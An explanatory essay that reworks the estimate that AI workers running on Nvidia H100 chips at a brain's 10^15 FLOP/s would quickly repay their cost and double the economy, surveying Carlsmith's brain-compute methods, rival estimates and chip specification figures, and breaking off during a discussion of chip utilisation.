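# Estimating how fast AI workers would repay their cost, and how fast the economy would double, from brain compute and chip prices

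## The calculation in brief

World output grows by roughly 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little over two decades. Economists who ask whether artificial intelligence could speed this up usually use growth models, which are equations that relate output to the number of workers, the stock of equipment and the state of technology. Some AI forecasters also use a much shorter calculation. They take an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, look up the price of a computer chip that performs about as much, and assume the chip could do a person's job for a person's wage. Dividing the price by the wage gives the time the chip would take to earn back its cost. If the owner spent the earnings on more chips, and those chips earned wages too, the price and the wage would also give a rate of growth.

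AI forecaster Tamay Besiroglu outlined the calculation on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025. He said a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, though he called the figure "a bit unclear". Nvidia's H100 AI chip does roughly as many and costs around $30,000, while a US worker earns $50,000 to $100,000 a year. From these figures, he estimated that the chip would soon repay its cost and that the economy would double in "maybe on the order of a year". Ege Erdil, his co-author and business partner, added the condition on which the estimate depends: "If you run the software of the human brain."

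A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that a computer stores as a fixed count of digits plus an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine completes per second, and 10^15 is a million billion. The H100 is a GPU (graphics processing unit), a type of chip that does thousands of these operations at once. AI models run mostly on GPUs and similar chips because nearly all their work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. A brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure its FLOP/s directly. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform the same tasks as well as a brain does, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

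### Why Besiroglu wanted a number

Besiroglu and Erdil had both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and had just founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. They expect AI to bring explosive growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines this as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year, about ten times today's growth rate.

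Patel asked them about the Baumol effect, which economists often raise as an objection. When some activities become far more productive and others don't, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. Besiroglu agreed that such bottlenecks are real, but complained that the objection, as he usually hears it, doesn't include an estimate of whether they would stretch the doubling time to two years, say, or five. He offered the chip calculation as an example of an argument that does produce a figure, which an opponent could then try to revise.

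In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at 65% if AI comes to do most human work, while the economist Matt Clancy put them at 10% to 20%. Clancy gave lower odds partly because US growth stayed near 2% a year through electricity, the chemical revolution and the computer. He also doubted that growth models hold up so far outside the conditions economists built them to explain. These probabilities leave open how fast the economy would grow.

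The two founders have a commercial stake in the forecast. Fortune reported that Mechanize predicts "explosive economic growth" from "completely automating labor", and Patel disclosed that he had invested in the company. But the argument is older than the company. Erdil and Besiroglu set out a version of it in their 2023 paper, as part of a full growth model, and the independent researcher Carl Shulman made a similar calculation on the same podcast in June 2023.

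### Redoing the arithmetic

A payback period is the time in which an asset's net earnings add up to its purchase cost. At $100,000 a year, a $30,000 chip earns back its price in 0.3 years, or 3.6 months. At $50,000 it takes 0.6 years, or 7.2 months. (This treats the whole wage as net earnings, as if the chip cost nothing to run.)

The number of chips doubles in less than one payback period if a firm reinvests its earnings as they come in. A firm with 1,000 of these chips, each earning $100,000 a year, would bring in about $274,000 a day, enough to buy nine more. If it saved that money for one payback period and then spent it all on chips, it would own 2,000 after 3.6 months. If it instead bought chips every day, the new ones would start earning immediately, and after a week it could afford nearly ten a day.

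This growth is exponential because the increase is always the same proportion of what already exists. The continuous growth rate g is yearly earnings divided by price, which at the higher wage is $100,000 / $30,000, or 3.33 per year. A quantity that grows at rate g doubles in 0.693 / g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Since g is one divided by the payback period in years, the doubling time with every dollar reinvested is 0.693 times the payback period, or 2.5 months at the higher wage and 5 months at the lower one.

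A growth rate of "30% a year" measures the change from the beginning of a year to its end, so it already includes growth on the growth within that year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the continuous rate, which here is the natural logarithm of 1.30, or 0.262. That gives 2.6 years. Dividing 0.693 by 0.30 gives 2.3 years, which is too short. The error is larger when growth is faster. For example, an economy that doubles every year grows by 100% a year, but its continuous rate is 69%.

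| | Continuous rate | Growth over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output today | 3% | 3% | 23 years |
| Explosive growth, at its threshold | 26% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Besiroglu's spoken estimate | 69% | 100% | 1 year |
| $30,000 chip, $50,000 wage | 167% | about 430% | 5 months |
| $30,000 chip, $100,000 wage | 333% | about 2,700% | 2.5 months |

So the inputs that Besiroglu listed give a doubling time 2.4 to 4.8 times shorter than a year. For the stock of chips to double in a year, each $30,000 chip has to yield about $20,800 a year for reinvestment, or 21% to 42% of the wage. The stock would also double in a year if each AI worker cost $72,000 to $144,000 to set up instead of $30,000.

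Besiroglu didn't itemise the difference, and since he said "on the order of", he may have been rounding. Many costs could also explain it. A chip needs a server, a building and a power supply. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts a chip's power draw at 700 watts, against 20 for a brain. A chip also runs below its peak speed, and it wears out or goes out of date. Erdil and Besiroglu's written version accounts for some of this by assuming the chip runs at 40% of its peak and by including energy costs.

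People also consume part of what an economy produces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy example in which automated factories could double in number in two years if they all made factories, but a quarter of them make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% in two years and takes about two and a half years to double. Allowing for all these things is sensible, but the allowance is an assumption, and anyone who repeats the one-year figure should be able to say what went into it.

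### Labour that money can buy

Plenty of equipment pays for itself within a year without doubling the economy. A busy café may recover the price of its espresso machine in a few months, but a second machine is worth little without a second barista. Most investment is limited in a similar way, because the economy as a whole can buy more machines but not more people. Each additional machine therefore has fewer workers to operate it and adds less.

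Erdil told Patel that 1% more capital (machines, buildings and so on) adds roughly 0.3% to output, while 1% more labour adds roughly 0.6%. On those numbers, an economy that doubles its capital but keeps the same workforce grows by only about 23%. The next doubling of capital costs twice as much and again adds about 23%, so growth through investment alone slows down.

An AI system that can do the whole job of a human worker changes this, because investment can then expand the workforce along with the equipment. Doubling both roughly doubles output, which leaves twice as much to invest in the next round. This growth doesn't have to slow down, at least until some other input runs short. Besiroglu said in his exchange with Clancy that biology limits human population growth to single-digit percentages a year, but the digital workers they discuss are "just computations on chips", so more money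 means more of them.

For years, China's economy grew by 10% or more annually, doubling about every seven years. Erdil told Patel that China did this with a massive build-up of capital and no comparable expansion of its labour force, whereas he expects AI to expand both. The chip calculation doesn't depend on AI speeding up invention. If a larger AI workforce also produced new technology faster, growth would be higher still.

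### Other versions of the same sum

Shulman's 2023 version, also in conversation with Patel, has the same structure but assumes a much higher wage. Skilled workers in rich countries can earn $100 an hour, and a GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a GPU that did such work would pay back its cost in a few weeks. A $30,000 chip would take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days without a break. Much of that speed comes from working around the clock. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he multiplied $100 by all 8,760 hours in a year and got close to $1 million. Even with the same figure for the brain's compute, Besiroglu and Shulman disagree by a factor of nine or more about what the chip would earn.

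Shulman also asked how long a set of computers, robots and factories would take to produce another set of the same size. A financial calculation can miss this physical limit, because a firm may have the money for a second chip after twelve days and still wait a long time for someone to make it.

In July 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* applied the comparison to rents. It argued that if a truly human-level software engineer could run on the equivalent of one H100, that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. This implies an actual rent of about $17,000 a year, at which a $30,000 chip would take about 21 months to earn back its price, before electricity and other costs. Renters are paying for what existing software can do with the chip, so the gap between the two rents roughly measures how far that software is from matching a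 human engineer on one H100.

### The steps, and the condition on all of them

Anyone who wants to redo the estimate with care has to make a choice at each of these points:

1. **Brain.** How many FLOP/s would be enough to match a human worker?
2. **Chip.** What does it cost to buy and run hardware that delivers this much in actual use, and not just on the specification sheet?
3. **Wage.** What would an AI worker earn, for how many hours a year, and would it still earn that once there were millions more like it?
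4. **Growth.** How much of the earnings goes into new AI workers after running costs, wear and consumption, and how fast does the economy then double?
5. **Checks.** Does the answer fit what working AI systems need, how fast factories can turn out chips and robots, and how much of the economy would have to wait for something else?

None of these steps produces the software, which under Erdil's condition must do a person's whole job with about as much computation as a brain uses. A program that did the job perfectly but needed ten H100s would take 3 to 6 years to repay its hardware at Besiroglu's wage figures. Even with every dollar reinvested, the doubling time would be 2 to 4 years, and part of that range is too slow to count as explosive growth.

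The calculation also does not predict when the software will arrive. Erdil told Patel that he expected AI able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu's estimate was perhaps five years earlier. Their forecast of 30% growth begins only once that software exists, so it is compatible with their doubts about how effective AI will be. *You Better Mechanize*, a critical review of the episode, finds it weird that they spent an hour on those doubts and then argued for such fast growth. The dates do affect the choice of chip. Software that arrives in 2040 or 2045 will run on hardware that nobody has designed yet, so the H100 at $30,000 is a placeholder for whatever a brain's worth of computation costs by then.

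## Choosing a figure for the brain's computation

Besiroglu's first input was 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reached the same number after consulting more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate for its work on when advanced AI might arrive, and the project grew out of arguments by one of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, described his numbers as "back-of-the-envelope calculations" and found no consensus about them in neuroscience or any other field.

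He tried four methods:

- **Mechanistic:** add up the computation needed to reproduce the signals between brain cells.
- **Functional:** find a program that does the job of some part of the brain, and scale up its FLOP/s to the whole.
- **Limit:** work out a ceiling from the brain's energy supply.
- **Communication:** start from how fast the brain moves information around.

The methods give results from 10^12 to about 10^21 FLOP/s, a billionfold range. Choosing 10^15 therefore depends on a judgement about which methods deserve the most weight, and it helps to know how each one works before adopting that figure.

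### What "enough" means

Carlsmith was looking for a number of FLOP/s sufficient for any cognitive task that a typical human brain can do. His examples include taking up to an hour to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it, and taking up to a week to review a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*. Only inputs and outputs count, so the program could work very differently from a brain and wouldn't have to be conscious.

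He explains the idea with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge out of bricks, and the only bridge you can study is an old steel one. You might work out how many bricks could replace the steel and conclude that 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. It also doesn't make much sense to call 100,000 bricks the "equivalent" of the steel bridge unless you say in what respect they are equivalent.

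An investor needs to know how much computation the first AI system able to do a worker's whole job will use. That could be more than a brain-based budget if its engineers find only wasteful methods, or less if they find better methods than evolution did. A sufficiency estimate can stand in for this figure only if Erdil's condition holds, that someone has software about as efficient as the brain's.

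### Counting the signals between brain cells

Carlsmith's report gives the mechanistic method the most space, and his conclusion gives it the most weight. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, which communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually triggers a release of chemicals that slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If the voltage rises above a threshold, the receiving neuron fires a spike too.

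The chemistry inside each cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the chemistry. Carlsmith estimates how much compute such a model would need by multiplying three numbers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
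| Spikes arriving at synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^15** | **10^17** |

The low and high columns are Carlsmith's. The middle column gives the geometric midpoint of each range (the square root of low times high), which is the natural midpoint when the ends differ by a factor of ten or more. The result is 10^15.

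The synapse count comes from multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. It is much less certain than the number of neurons, because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

The assumed firing rate makes a large difference to the estimate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates used rates around that. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion synapses by 200 calculations a second per synapse and got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. With the same number of synapses and Carlsmith's firing rates, the total would be 10^13 to 10^14.

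Carlsmith's main reason for the lower rates is energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated the rate in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 a second. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but they tend to miss the less active cells. Several experts Carlsmith consulted nevertheless used 1 to 10 a second, and a rate of 10 would raise the top of Carlsmith's range to 10^18.

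The lowest figure for the last input, one FLOP per arriving spike, covers only adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The highest, 100, allows for more complex processing. For example, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allots 40 FLOP to the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith assumes low-precision arithmetic. He guesses that 8-bit numbers, which can take 256 different values, would be precise enough, because studies of synapses mostly find that each one stores about five bits or fewer. The precision matters when matching the estimate to a chip, because specification sheets list different speeds for different number formats.

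### What the multiplication leaves out

The table covers the arrival of spikes, but a model also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but many models recalculate every neuron's state at short, regular intervals, whether or not anything has happened, which makes up for the smaller number.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
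|---|---|---|
| Simple on-off rule used in artificial neural networks, every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model, every millisecond | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the flow of charged particles, every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

The range is again 10^13 to 10^17. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary and treats the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's model as a decent default. Izhikevich's model can reproduce many known firing patterns with about a hundredth of the computation.

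The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Carlsmith includes it because brains can learn new jobs. His best guess is again up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, partly because training an artificial network the standard way takes only about twice as much compute as running it, since each forward pass needs one backward pass. Several of the experts he consulted thought a similar ratio was reasonable for the brain, though others were open to much higher numbers.

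He also looked at slower chemical signals, direct electrical connections between cells, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. He expects none of them to change the total much. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, for instance, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy. (Textbooks long put the ratio of glia to neurons at ten to one. Carlsmith gives this as an example of how wrong widely cited facts about the brain can be.)

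The synapse calculation depends heavily on the assumption that synapses require computation only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse every millisecond would start at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, before any allowance for complexity. Carlsmith regards the extra computation for idle synapses as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one, and he may well be right about what is possible in principle. But he also notes that ordinary implementations of neural networks waste computation multiplying by zero, so a buyer of today's chips could pay for some computation on idle synapses.

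A deeper weakness is that synapses and spikes may be the wrong things to count. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying his own method to a computer chip, as if nobody knew how it worked. Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch up to 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per switch gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 10^14. The method overshoots by a factor of 200,000 because each useful operation takes thousands of transistors. Operations in the brain may likewise take groups of neurons. In some recordings, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can be summarized by about ten independent variables.

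The method could also miss something essential. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. This suggests that a wiring diagram and a standard model of the neuron are not enough to reproduce behaviour. It is little evidence about the size of the FLOP/s budget, because Carlsmith didn't think a lack of FLOP/s was the main obstacle.

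### Comparing parts of the brain with programs

The functional method takes a program that already does what some part of the brain does and divides the program's FLOP/s by that part's share of the brain. This avoids having to decide which biological details matter. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the method with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Moravec assumed that each carries the result of ten edge or motion detections a second, and he knew from his work on robot vision that one detection takes about 100 calculations. The retina therefore does about 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina, which Moravec rounded up to 100,000, giving 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

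Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina adapts to changes in light, anticipates where moving objects will be, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Later researchers trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send in response to natural images. Scaled up to a million cells, these networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

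That scaling is uncertain. One of the networks uses about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell when it predicts the handful of cells in a typical experiment, but only 10^7 per cell if 2,500 cells share most of the computation. Carlsmith used the lower number and said he had no clear idea how many cells to assume. The step from retina to brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, volume, energy use or synapses. The resulting estimates for the brain are 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s with Moravec's retina and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s with the neural networks.

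Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier of the time, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so a program that kept up with them would use 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle estimate then takes three steps:

1. The classifier falls short of human vision, so multiply by 100 to get 10^12 FLOP/s.
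2. Assume that this kind of recognition takes up 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. That is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain.
3. Divide 10^12 by that share, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Other plausible inputs give figures from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith calls the multiplier and the 1% "very made-up". He doubts that the percentage has a true value, because recognising an object overlaps with moving, predicting and remembering, and none of these has a brain region to itself.

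The functional method is therefore a weak check on the mechanistic one. An estimate much above 10^17 from the classifier requires assuming that the classifier does only about a thousandth of what 1% of the primary visual cortex does. That is possible, but Carlsmith takes the need for this assumption as a mild sign that his mechanistic range isn't far too low.

### Limits from energy and communication

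A brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much ordinary computing that power can support. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases heat of at least Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules a second, which is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Ordinary arithmetic erases information because it turns two numbers into one. Adding 58 and 23 gives 81, but you can't recover 58 and 23 from 81 alone. An 8-bit operation that doesn't keep its inputs erases at least eight bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do at most about 10^21 such operations a second. The multiplication circuits in current chips erase about 512 bits per operation, which would lower the limit to about 10^19.

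These ceilings apply to a machine that does ordinary arithmetic, and the brain may not be one. In theory, a computer can avoid nearly all erasures by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. If the brain did this, reproducing its work with ordinary arithmetic could take more than 10^21 FLOP per second. Most of the experts Carlsmith cites found that very unlikely, because the brain's parts are nowhere near that energy-efficient. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the heat of erasing one bit. Carlsmith is therefore confident in the ceiling more because neurons waste so much energy than because of Landauer's principle.

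Carlsmith briefly describes the communication method in a companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). A well-designed machine should balance computing with moving data, because too little communication leaves its processors idle. If the brain is balanced similarly to a computer, its communication speed is some evidence of its computing speed.

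Carlsmith reports two such estimates, neither of which he had checked, and they differ by a factor of at least 100. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged the brain's communication capacity to be comparable to a V100's or lower, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike through a synapse as one step across a network, and got 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each such step on a standard test, so the same ratio would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The obvious weakness of both estimates is that they assume the brain balances communication and computation as computers do, even though the relative resources needed for wiring and arithmetic are very different in brains and chips.

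### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough to do everything a brain can do, provided someone creates the software. He gives a probability of less than 10% that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He also says that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s seems a plausible range for how much is enough, but he doesn't attach a probability to it.

People who quote the report can easily mistake 10^13 to 10^17 for a range that almost certainly contains the answer. "More likely than not" could mean 51%, which would leave a 49% chance that 10^15 falls short. Up to 10 points of that could lie above 10^21, so at least 39% would be spread between 10^15 and 10^21.

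Carlsmith found the arguments for lower compute budgets stronger than those for higher ones. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable parts that fit inside a skull and used little energy, and it could not start the design again. Engineers don't have those restrictions. But he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more inclined toward low estimates than their field as a whole.

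### Why other estimates differ so much

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated the brain's computation at about 10^21 FLOP/s in a 2015 blog post and called this a lower bound. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study of whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain into software), listed requirements from 10^15 to 10^43, depending on how detailed the emulation is. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each author counted.

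| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP/s, or similar operations |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up to the brain | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 synapses, each doing 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Sarpeshkar | Synapses with fading effects, plus learning and firing | at least 6 × 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | Every neuron and synapse in a particular brain | 10^18 |
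| Dettmers | Computation in the branches of each neuron, mostly in the cerebellum | 10^21 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | The random behaviour of every molecule | 10^43 |

Emulating a particular person's brain is much more demanding than doing a job, because the emulation has to keep any detail that might carry the person's memories and habits. At a 2007 workshop on emulation, the participants' informal consensus was that the necessary detail lay somewhere between a spiking network and the cell's full chemistry, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Those figures are too high for the chip calculation, which needs only the compute required to do the work.

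Dettmers had a different reason for his high number. He argued that older estimates were out of date because they treat a neuron as a simple adding device. A neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites, and experiments had shown that dendrites can produce their own spikes. He thought this made a single neuron resemble a small convolutional network, a type of image-recognition program that slides a set of filters over its input. He estimated filter sizes for the main cell types and added up the arithmetic operations.

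Two of his choices push the total up. He used convolution to approximate the flow of charge through a neuron because software can learn the filters from data. He describes convolution as very computationally complex, and simulators usually use a step-by-step method that takes less computation. He also attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that contains most of the brain's neurons. That would be odd, because the cerebellum uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy, according to Carlsmith. Some people born without a cerebellum also reportedly have only mildly affected intelligence, although others have severe impairments.

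Dettmers's inputs are also hard to reconcile. He gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, but he gives most neurons in the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, 5,000 to 15,000 synapses each. The synapses in the cerebrum alone would then total more than 100 trillion.

In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues provided better evidence that neurons are complicated. They trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. Carlsmith calculates that their network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the total Dettmers reached by a different method. When the researchers removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulation, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from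 that receptor.

Carlsmith treats this as a real but limited reason to choose a higher figure. The researchers expected that a smaller network might be enough. Predicting an object's behaviour can also take far more computation than the object itself could be used to perform. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane couldn't do a supercomputer's work.

He also sets out an argument, suggested by Amodei, that dendrites can't add very much computation. Adding up a neuron's 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 FLOP, and deciding whether the sum is large enough to fire might take 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, and each branch applies its own decision before passing on its result, the total rises to 1,120 FLOP, an increase of 11%. Even with as many decisions as inputs, which is the most a branching tree would allow, the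 total would rise only about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the branches need updating every millisecond while spikes are rare, because 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could then multiply the budget by a similar number.

These calculations reflect a disagreement about evolution. Dettmers thinks it has optimised the brain so thoroughly that expecting to match it with much less computation is "rather arrogant". He grants some truth to the usual reply, that aeroplanes outfly birds without copying their feathers, but answers that nobody knows which details of the brain can be left out in the same way. That's a fair point about how little neuroscience can settle, but it also means nobody can be sure that the details requiring the most computation matter. Carlsmith would reply that evolution optimised the brain under constraints that engineers don't face.

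### Whether FLOP/s is the right measure

A computer needs memory as well as arithmetic, and it has to move data between the two. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has enough of everything else to keep its arithmetic units busy. He says that his estimates therefore don't show which actual computers could match a brain, and that FLOP/s are often not what limits AI or brain simulations. When Izhikevich ran a simulation of the brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every synapse, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

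At about five bits per synapse, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would hold roughly 60 to 600 terabytes, which is hundreds or thousands of times the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100. A program that had to store all of that could not run on one such chip, even if the chip had more than enough FLOP/s. A human-level worker could quite possibly need much less memory, since nobody knows how much of what synapses store is redundant or irrelevant to a job. But the same uncertainty applies to the brain's FLOP/s, and the usual calculation uses the brain's figure for FLOP/s while ignoring its figure for memory.

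Most computers also lose time moving numbers between memory and processor, whereas the brain stores and processes information in the same place. Dettmers argued in 2015 that the standard ranking of supercomputers was based on raw arithmetic speed, and that some of those machines would have run a neural network more slowly than a desktop computer because their processors spent so long waiting for data.

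The number of FLOP needed to match a given amount of brain activity also depends on the task. Multiplying two long numbers takes a person many seconds and a vast number of spikes, but a chip does it in one FLOP. The brain probably gets more out of each spike when it spots predators or food, because it evolved to do that and not long multiplication. A single figure for the whole brain leaves out this variation between tasks. Machines with far less than 10^15 FLOP/s have been better than people at some parts of a job for decades.

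Learning also complicates the estimate. In most AI systems, training and running are separate, and training takes far more compute. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. The chip calculation leaves out training, which is reasonable for the cost of one more worker, because every copy of a program can share the same training. It is less reasonable if the job requires each worker to keep learning from experience, as most people do. Carlsmith's estimate includes enough compute to learn at the brain's pace, but only if someone finds a learning method as efficient as the brain's.

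FLOP/s is still a practical measure because chip makers publish it, prices follow it fairly closely, and every calculation takes some minimum amount of arithmetic however good the memory is. It is best to treat the brain's FLOP/s as one of several hardware requirements and to check separately that the hardware has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

### Picking a central value and a range

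10^15 FLOP/s is a sensible central value, and no other single figure has better support. It is the midpoint of the mechanistic range, it falls within the estimates from the visual cortex, and Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not to be enough. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose many of the inputs himself and rounded them to the nearest power of ten.

A reasonable starting range is 10^13 to 10^17. Because it spans four powers of ten, it should be treated on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies by ten. The central value on that scale is the geometric average, 10^15. The ordinary average is about 5 × 10^16, which is 50 times higher and depends almost entirely on the upper end of the range.

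10^21 is worth running as a separate case, outside the main range. It covers the possibility that Dettmers or the single-neuron work is right about the brain and that no shortcut exists. One AI worker would then need about a million H100s, and the argument for fast growth from brain-sized software would fail until computing became enormously cheaper. Under Carlsmith's probabilities, this outcome is possible but unlikely.

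The choice of figure should depend on the purpose of the estimate. An estimate of what is possible in the long run, after decades of work on better algorithms, could reasonably use a figure below 10^15, as Carlsmith's arguments about evolution suggest. An estimate for the first AI systems to do a whole job should probably use a higher figure, because early versions of a technology are rarely efficient. It should also give more weight to how much compute working systems use than to evidence about neurons.

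Anyone choosing a figure should write down the number format and firing rate it assumes. An estimate in 8-bit operations can't be compared directly with a chip speed quoted for 32-bit ones, and assuming 100 spikes a second instead of one multiplies the estimate by 100. The cost of an AI worker rises in proportion to the brain figure, so a worker that takes four months to repay its hardware at 10^15 FLOP/s would take more than 30 years at 10^17.

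## Working out what a brain's worth of chip capacity costs

Besiroglu treated one H100 as equivalent to one brain. That's a fair first guess for a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, but the chip's data sheet lists several speeds, no chip runs at its top speed all day, and a chip also needs a server, a building and a power supply. Depending on how a forecaster handles these points, the estimated cost of an AI worker can be ten times lower or higher for the same chip at the same price.

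The sum itself is short:

cost per AI worker = (brain FLOP/s ÷ useful FLOP/s per chip) × outlay per chip

A chip's useful FLOP/s are its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, the share of that peak it reaches in real use. Matching a brain often takes a fractional number of chips, which is fine as long as many AI workers share a large group of chips.

### Which line of the data sheet to read

NVIDIA lists eight speeds for the standard H100, from 34 trillion to 3,958 trillion operations a second. Much of the difference comes from how many bits each number takes up. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed, but it also reduces accuracy. One of the 8-bit formats that NVIDIA (2022) described when it announced the chip has only three bits for a number's digits, so it can represent 16, 18 and 20 but has to round 17 and 19.

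Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for his brain estimate, so the chip's 8-bit speed is the right comparison. If the software needs 16 bits, the speed would be half that.

The asterisk on the sheet's fastest figures means "with sparsity". University of Tübingen's *H100*, a guide for users of the university's computing cluster, says the values without sparsity are half as large. A neural network is sparse if many of its stored numbers are zero. When two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, the H100 can skip those multiplications and finish in half the time. NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, so 1,979 trillion operations a second become 3,958 trillion. The lower figure, which counts only the operations the chip performs, is the "dense" speed.

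The H100's peak is about 1 × 10^15 FLOP/s for dense 16-bit arithmetic, 2 × 10^15 for dense 8-bit and 4 × 10^15 for sparse 8-bit. The dense 8-bit figure fits the brain estimate best. Carlsmith's budget counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, so it already leaves out idle synapses. The sparse figure includes multiplications the chip skips, so using it would count that saving twice.

### How much of the peak a chip reaches

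A chip often sits idle until data arrives from memory. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes, or 3.35 trillion 8-bit numbers, a second. The chip could do about 590 operations at its dense 8-bit speed in the time it takes to fetch one number.

A language model requires far less work than that per number. Each number stored in the model is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or part of a word) the model processes. A chip writing one reply at a time does 2 operations per number fetched and reaches about 0.3% of its peak. Operators avoid this by working on many replies at once, so each number fetched is used for all of them. Reaching 40% of the peak takes at least 120 replies at a time.

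If the software resembles today's language models, an AI worker can use its hardware efficiently only by sharing the chips with a hundred or more others running the same model. A firm that employs thousands of AI workers can arrange this, and a firm that wants just one would probably rent a share of someone else's machines.

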